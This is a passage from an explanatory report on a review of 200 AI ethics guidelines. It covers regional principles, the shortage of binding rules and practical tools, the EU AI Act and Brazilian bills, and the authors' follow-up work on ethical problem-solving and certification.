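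Missing regions can still influence AI ethics guidelines indirectly, through intergovernmental documents. Zhu describes how Zeng Yi, who led the work on the *Beijing AI Principles* and helped compile one of the review's two source collections, proposed "harmonious symbiosis" between humans and AI as a core value for UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics. Several Asian and African experts and governments approved, but other delegates would not accept the word "harmony". The final text, which all 193 member states adopted, uses the phrase "peaceful, just and interconnected societies". Part of the idea survived, but counting the principles in the final text would not reveal its origin.

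### Guidelines from these regions since 2022

Regional organisations have since published their own guidelines. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) released a guide to AI governance and ethics in February 2024 and extended it to generative AI a year later, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The African Union published its *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* in July 2024. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) compares the national strategies of six Gulf countries. The table compares all three with the review's top five.

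| Principle | ASEAN's seven principles | Six Gulf strategies | African Union's eight principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Yes | 5 of 6 | Yes, together with ethics |
| Safety and reliability | Yes, as two principles | 3 of 6 | Under peace and prosperity |
| Fairness | Yes | 4 of 6 | Under inclusion and diversity |
| Privacy | Yes | 6 of 6 | No |
| Accountability | Yes | 5 of 6 | No |

ASEAN's list contains all of the top five and adds only human-centredness. In the Santiago Declaration of October 2023, Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted all ten principles of the UNESCO recommendation, which cover the top five and others such as sustainability and human oversight. But neither text is independent evidence that the regions share these priorities. Okolo and Raji describe ASEAN's principles as similar to those of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries, and the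 Santiago signatories took theirs directly from UNESCO. Governments may adopt an international list because they agree with it, or because a ready-made list saves work and makes cooperation easier.

The African Union's strategy departs furthest from the review's ranking. Its first principle is "Local First", which means AI in Africa should above all address African problems, such as healthcare and food security, with African solutions. None of the review's 17 groups matches this exactly, although technological sovereignty comes close. Other principles concern regional cooperation and public education. The strategy covers privacy and accountability in its sections on risks and regulation rather than among its principles.

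Its plan for ethical rules also includes the protection of children and intellectual property, the two rarest principles in the review. The plan invokes Ubuntu, an African ethical tradition that the strategy describes as putting the community above individuality. Solidarity would have been the natural heading for this, and the PUCRS team might have kept that heading if its sample had contained more African documents.

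National strategies in Africa put even more weight on development. In *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, Iluobe and Selvan (2026) graded how prominent various concerns were in the strategies of 13 countries. All 13 scored high for economic development. Only Nigeria and Morocco scored high for safety, a category that includes ethics and governance in general, and six countries scored low. The risks discussed in the strategies are mainly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. Privacy, bias and security correspond to principles in the review's top five, while disinformation and jobs relate to truthfulness and labour rights, two of its least common.

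The type of document probably explains much of this emphasis, so it may not reflect a specifically African outlook. Governments write national strategies largely to plan investment and training, whereas the review's sample also contains many codes of ethics. Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, found the same emphasis worldwide. Of the 74 national strategies they coded, 71 support AI research and 61 aim to build national capacity. Ethical use of AI is a principle in 68, but human rights are a goal in only 23, and fewer than 35 mention human dignity or diversity and inclusion.

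Faveri and Bhasin also found that African national strategies closely match the African Union's, and suggest that governments with little capacity of their own used it as a template. This can only be part of the explanation, because any national strategy from before July 2024 predates the African Union's.

Their study is less informative about Latin America because they excluded strategies that were not in English. Of the ten strategies they list from Latin America and the Caribbean, six are in Spanish. The PUCRS team could have included these because it could read Spanish.

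## Do the guidelines say how to apply or enforce their principles, and what did the authors build next?

Most of the 200 guidelines list values that developers should respect but don't explain how to build a system that respects them, a problem often called the principle-practice gap. Very few propose rules that a state could enforce. Corrêa and colleagues measured both problems by classifying every document in three ways.

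Worldwide AI Ethics classifies the content of each document as normative, descriptive or practical, and one document can be all three. Normative content sets out what people should do with AI, and descriptive content defines what AI is. Practical content supplies a tool, such as a self-assessment questionnaire or an algorithm that reduces bias in a model.

The team gave each document one of three labels for its form of regulation: recommendation, self-regulation by industry and other organisations, or government regulation. They also distinguished soft law, which nobody is obliged to follow, from legally binding requirements and prohibitions. A document can contain both.

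| Classification | Category | Documents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Normative | 192 | 96% |
| Content | Descriptive | 111 | 55.5% |
| Content | Practical | 4 or 54 | 2% or 27% |
| Form of regulation | Recommendation | 112 | 56% |
| Form of regulation | Self-regulation or voluntary commitment | 48 | 24% |
| Form of regulation | Government regulation | 40 | 20% |
| Legal force | Soft law | 196 | 98% |
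| Legal force | Binding rules | 9 | 4.5% |

The 89 documents that do not define AI would be hard to turn into law. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a definition can also be too narrow. A law that covered only systems that learn from data would not apply to a benefits office that rejected applicants using a program based on hand-written rules, even if that program was just as unfair.

### How many guidelines offer practical tools?

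The published figures conflict on how many of the guidelines are practical, meaning that they offer tools. The June 2022 preprint gives 27% of the sample, or 54 documents, while the journal article and the press release give 2%, or four documents. Under either figure, most of the guidelines offer no tools.

There is some reason to suspect the lower figure, which may be missing a 7, because the sentence in the article that reports it contains another mistake. It says that normative documents also have descriptive content "a third of the time", but with 192 normative and 111 descriptive documents in a sample of 200, at least 103 must be both, which is more than half of the normative ones.

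In his July 2023 summary, Corrêa also wrote that the United Kingdom leads in proposing binding regulation "aided by practical tools". For that to be true, at least one document must be both binding and practical. If the two features were unrelated, the chance of at least one such document would be about 17% with four practical documents and 94% with 54. But they may well be related, since a government that imposes a duty has a reason to supply a tool for complying with it.

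These are only hints, and the correct figure is still unknown. Counting the practical labels in the archived data, *Nkluge-correa/worldwide_AI-ethics* (2023), or in the raw table that Corrêa and colleagues keep on GitHub could settle it. Comparing the two would be worthwhile, in case the team reclassified documents between versions.

Even the higher figure would not show that developers have tools that work. Corrêa and colleagues note that most of the practical methods lack empirical support. Under their definition, a document with a questionnaire counts as practical even if no one has shown that filling it in leads to a better system.

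### How many propose binding rules?

The shares for legal force add up to 102.5% because some documents contain both soft law and binding rules. Soft law appears in 196 documents and binding rules in 9. If each of the 200 documents belongs to at least one category, five contain both, 191 contain only soft law, and four contain only binding rules.

Companies and campaign groups cannot make law, so it is fairer to look at governments alone. Of the 48 government documents, nine (18.7%) propose binding rules, and no other documents in the sample do. The "government regulation" category is easy to misread because it includes non-binding guidance. At least 31 of its 40 documents contain no binding rules.

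Six of the nine binding documents came from Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom. Corrêa and colleagues see signs of a move towards stricter regulation, but nine documents are too few to establish a trend. Their stronger evidence is from the AI Index, an annual report on the field, which recorded one AI-related bill in 2016 and 18 in 2021.

The team's search terms also lowered the share of documents that were legally binding. Phrases such as "Artificial Intelligence Principles" and "Code of Conduct" mostly find documents that call themselves principles or codes, so the team could easily have missed a data protection law that applies to AI. The 4.5% figure describes guidelines and is weak evidence of how much AI use was already subject to law.

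The Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025), which analyses a database of mostly government-led AI initiatives, also reports that legally binding regulation remains limited worldwide, even though hundreds of AI policies exist. So the scarcity of binding rules in the 2023 review is probably not just a result of including so many companies and non-profits.

### Do principles change anything without law?

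Three members of the review team, Corrêa, De Oliveira and Massmann, had already argued in *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) that AI ethics guidelines change very little. They compare AI ethics with medical ethics, which also relies on broad principles, and borrow much of the comparison from the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt. Doctors share the goal of restoring health, have a long ethical tradition, and can lose their licence for misconduct, whereas software developers work towards whatever goals the market sets and in most places need no licence.

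Their best evidence is a controlled study by McNamara and colleagues, who gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers ethical dilemmas from software work. The researchers found no evidence that the code of ethics of the ACM, a large computing association, affected the participants' decisions. This is a fairly direct test, but only of one code and of decisions about hypothetical cases. It does not show that a company policy with consequences for breaking it would be equally ineffective.

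Corrêa and his co-authors also cite interviews by Vakkuri and colleagues at three Finnish healthcare start-ups. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected it to pay more attention to ethics than other sectors. The developers recognised transparency as an objective but did not formally pursue it. When asked about responsibility, one answered that their job was to keep the project on schedule. Three start-ups are too few to show how common this attitude is, but the interviews suggest that a code might have no effect because nobody has made ethics part of the work.

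The three authors conclude that AI needs regulation, and they would start by licensing developers and teaching applied ethics as part of their training. This might help, but it seems incomplete. In the start-ups, the pressure to keep to a schedule presumably came from the business as a whole, and licensed programmers would face it too.

Elizabeth Seger, whose defence of principles the review cites, concedes that they are a poor starting point for rules and sees their main value as their influence on culture. The McNamara study is weak evidence against this view, since a culture would take longer to change than an experiment lasts. Corrêa and his co-authors do call principles a starting point, though "not the end destination", and want law to follow. The two views are compatible because a profession can have both shared values and enforceable rules. Doctors, for example, have an ethical tradition,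 but they follow the rules partly because courts and licensing bodies enforce them.

Lists of principles are therefore useful when legislatures use them to draft enforceable duties, but may do more harm than good when legislatures cite them as a reason to wait. Jobin and colleagues had reported the suspicion that companies use voluntary guidelines to avoid regulation altogether.

In September 2021, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies approved Bill 21/2020, which set out foundations and principles for AI. Corrêa and his co-authors welcomed the attention to the subject but objected that Brazil was still far from having a bill with prohibitions and sanctions. In 2022, AIRES at PUCRS prepared a technical note for the Senate on the weaknesses of this bill and two others, 5051/2019 and 872/2021.

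### What has become binding since 2022?

The European Union's AI Act is the most prominent binding law to emerge since the review's sample closed. *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (Corrêa and Mönig, 2024) summarises how it works. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and the EU institutions reached a political agreement in December 2023. It sorts AI systems into four classes of risk: minimal, limited, high and unacceptable. Most duties concern high-risk systems, whose providers may have to document them, assess their risks and prove that they comply. The Act also covers systems developed outside the EU if they are sold in the EU or affect people there.

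A company that ignores a set of principles it has signed risks its reputation, but one that breaks the EU AI Act's prohibitions can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum is €140 million. The Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties take effect in stages that run beyond the end of 2026.

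In Brazil, Bill 2338/2023 replaced earlier proposals as the focus of debate. The research organisation Data Privacy Brasil (2024) compared the Brazilian discussion with AI regulation elsewhere and warned against copying foreign law uncritically. The Senate passed the bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

### How ethical problem-solving works

While legislators worked on binding rules, part of the team tried to narrow the gap between principles and practice with a method called ethical problem-solving (EPS). *Crossing the principle–practice gap in AI ethics with ethical problem-solving* presented the method in 2024. Four of its eight developers had also written the review. The project is credited to the AI Robotics Ethics Society, and some of the developers also belonged to the RAIES network.

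In *Ethical Problem-Solving*, Corrêa, Santos and colleagues divide the method into an evaluation stage and a recommendation stage. They present it as a form of "ethics as a service", in which developers get ethical assessment and advice from a platform instead of working everything out from a list of principles. In a hypothetical example, a company is building a program that ranks job applicants by their CVs.

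In the evaluation stage, the company fills in algorithmic impact assessments, which are surveys about a system's likely effects. It might report that the program influences who gets an interview, that nobody has compared its results for men and women, and that rejected applicants cannot find out why. The company deletes the CVs after three months, and the model is small enough to run on an ordinary computer.

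The answers then determine an impact level for each principle. In a simple version of this scoring, five questions about fairness might be worth up to two points each, with any total above two thirds of the maximum counting as high. If the company's answers score eight out of ten, the program has a high impact on fairness. The same program might also be rated high for transparency, intermediate for privacy and low for sustainability. Separate levels are more useful than one overall grade because the company can see where to focus its effort.

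The recommendation stage takes the form "why, should, how". For fairness, the advice to the company might run as follows:

- **Why:** a program trained on past hiring decisions can learn to repeat the prejudices behind them.
- **Should:** because the impact is high, the company should compare results for different groups before using the program, and correct any unjustified gap.
- **How:** the company can use code that calculates the share of each group that the program shortlists. If it picks 200 of 500 men (40%) and 60 of 250 women (24%), women's chances are only 0.6 times those of men.

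A guideline that says "AI should be fair" leaves all of these steps to the company. Even with EPS, someone has to judge whether a ratio of 0.9 would be acceptable and whether equal shortlisting rates are the right measure of fairness for this job.

The surveys also depend on accurate answers. A company that wants to launch quickly has a reason to describe its system as harmless, and one that has never checked for bias may not know that it has a problem. Adding up points can also hide a serious answer among several harmless ones. In the simple scoring above, a program with a single disastrous flaw would get two points out of ten and count as low-impact. A good survey needs some answers that lead to a high impact level on their own.

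### Does it work?

The team built a public demonstration of EPS and released it with code and tutorials, showing that the method can be turned into working software. Testing whether developers who use it build better systems would require a trial on real projects.

The McNamara study suggests how to design one. Researchers could randomly assign development teams to use either EPS or an ordinary list of principles, then have independent reviewers compare the resulting systems without knowing which team used which. The reviewers should measure the systems themselves, for example the gap in shortlisting rates, because developers could easily learn to write better answers to ethics questions without changing anything else. Corrêa has built a web application for a related experiment on how ethical guidelines influence developers' decisions.

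An easier test would be to ask two people to independently fill in the surveys for the same system. If one gets "high" for privacy and the other "low", the recommendations depend too much on who answers. If their results agree, researchers could check whether systems rated high-impact later cause more complaints or incidents than the others.

### Requirements for certification

Corrêa took a similar approach in his work on certification at the University of Bonn. He and Julia Maria Mönig wrote their catalogue of requirements there for a project on certified AI, with funding from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. The catalogue is not an AIRES or RAIES publication.

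The catalogue gives requirements and recommended tools for six principles: fairness, privacy, safety, sustainability, transparency and truthfulness. For each principle, Corrêa and Mönig also give examples of systems in each of the AI Act's four risk classes, so developers can judge how strictly to apply the requirements. Their only requirement for a system with unacceptable risk is to shut it down.

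Their choice of principles only partly follows the review's ranking. Truthfulness has its own chapter although few guidelines mention it, while accountability, one of the review's top five, is one of four general principles behind the whole catalogue. Corrêa and Mönig say they also drew on experts and recent AI research. That seems sensible, but it means the review's counts alone can't justify the selection.

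They also cite the review as evidence that people agree on what the leading principles mean "in a general sense". That reading is more optimistic than the review, which gives examples of conflicting definitions. A certifier needs more than general agreement, because two inspectors who understand fairness differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same product.

Some of the general requirements are specific enough to check. For example, people should be told when they are dealing with a machine, and a certifier can test this by using the system. Others are much vaguer, such as the requirement that developers include "as many vantage points as possible" in the design process. No certifier could say when a company has included enough. Corrêa and Mönig acknowledge that ethics rarely allows yes-or-no answers and that the requirements can conflict. But certification usually ends in a yes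 or a no, so someone would have to set the thresholds that the requirements leave open.

### Other follow-up work

The team's plot of more than 1,400 definitions as points in space was one of the first projects to grow out of the review. Corrêa's other work since then has been more technical. His Teeny-Tiny Castle is a free collection of Python lessons that teach developers to make models easier to interpret, test them for unfairness and protect them against failures. It addresses the shortage of practical tools more directly than another list of principles would, but it only helps people who can program or are willing to learn.

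In his doctoral thesis, *Dynamic Normativity*, Corrêa examines what conditions are necessary and sufficient for an AI system to be aligned with human values. As part of the thesis, he developed Aira, a series of chatbots for research on this problem. He trained them on examples of instructions and suitable responses, then on pairs of responses in which one was preferred to the other. This work took him from studying what institutions say about values to studying how a model might learn them. Someone still has to decide which values the model should learn when choosing the preferred responses.
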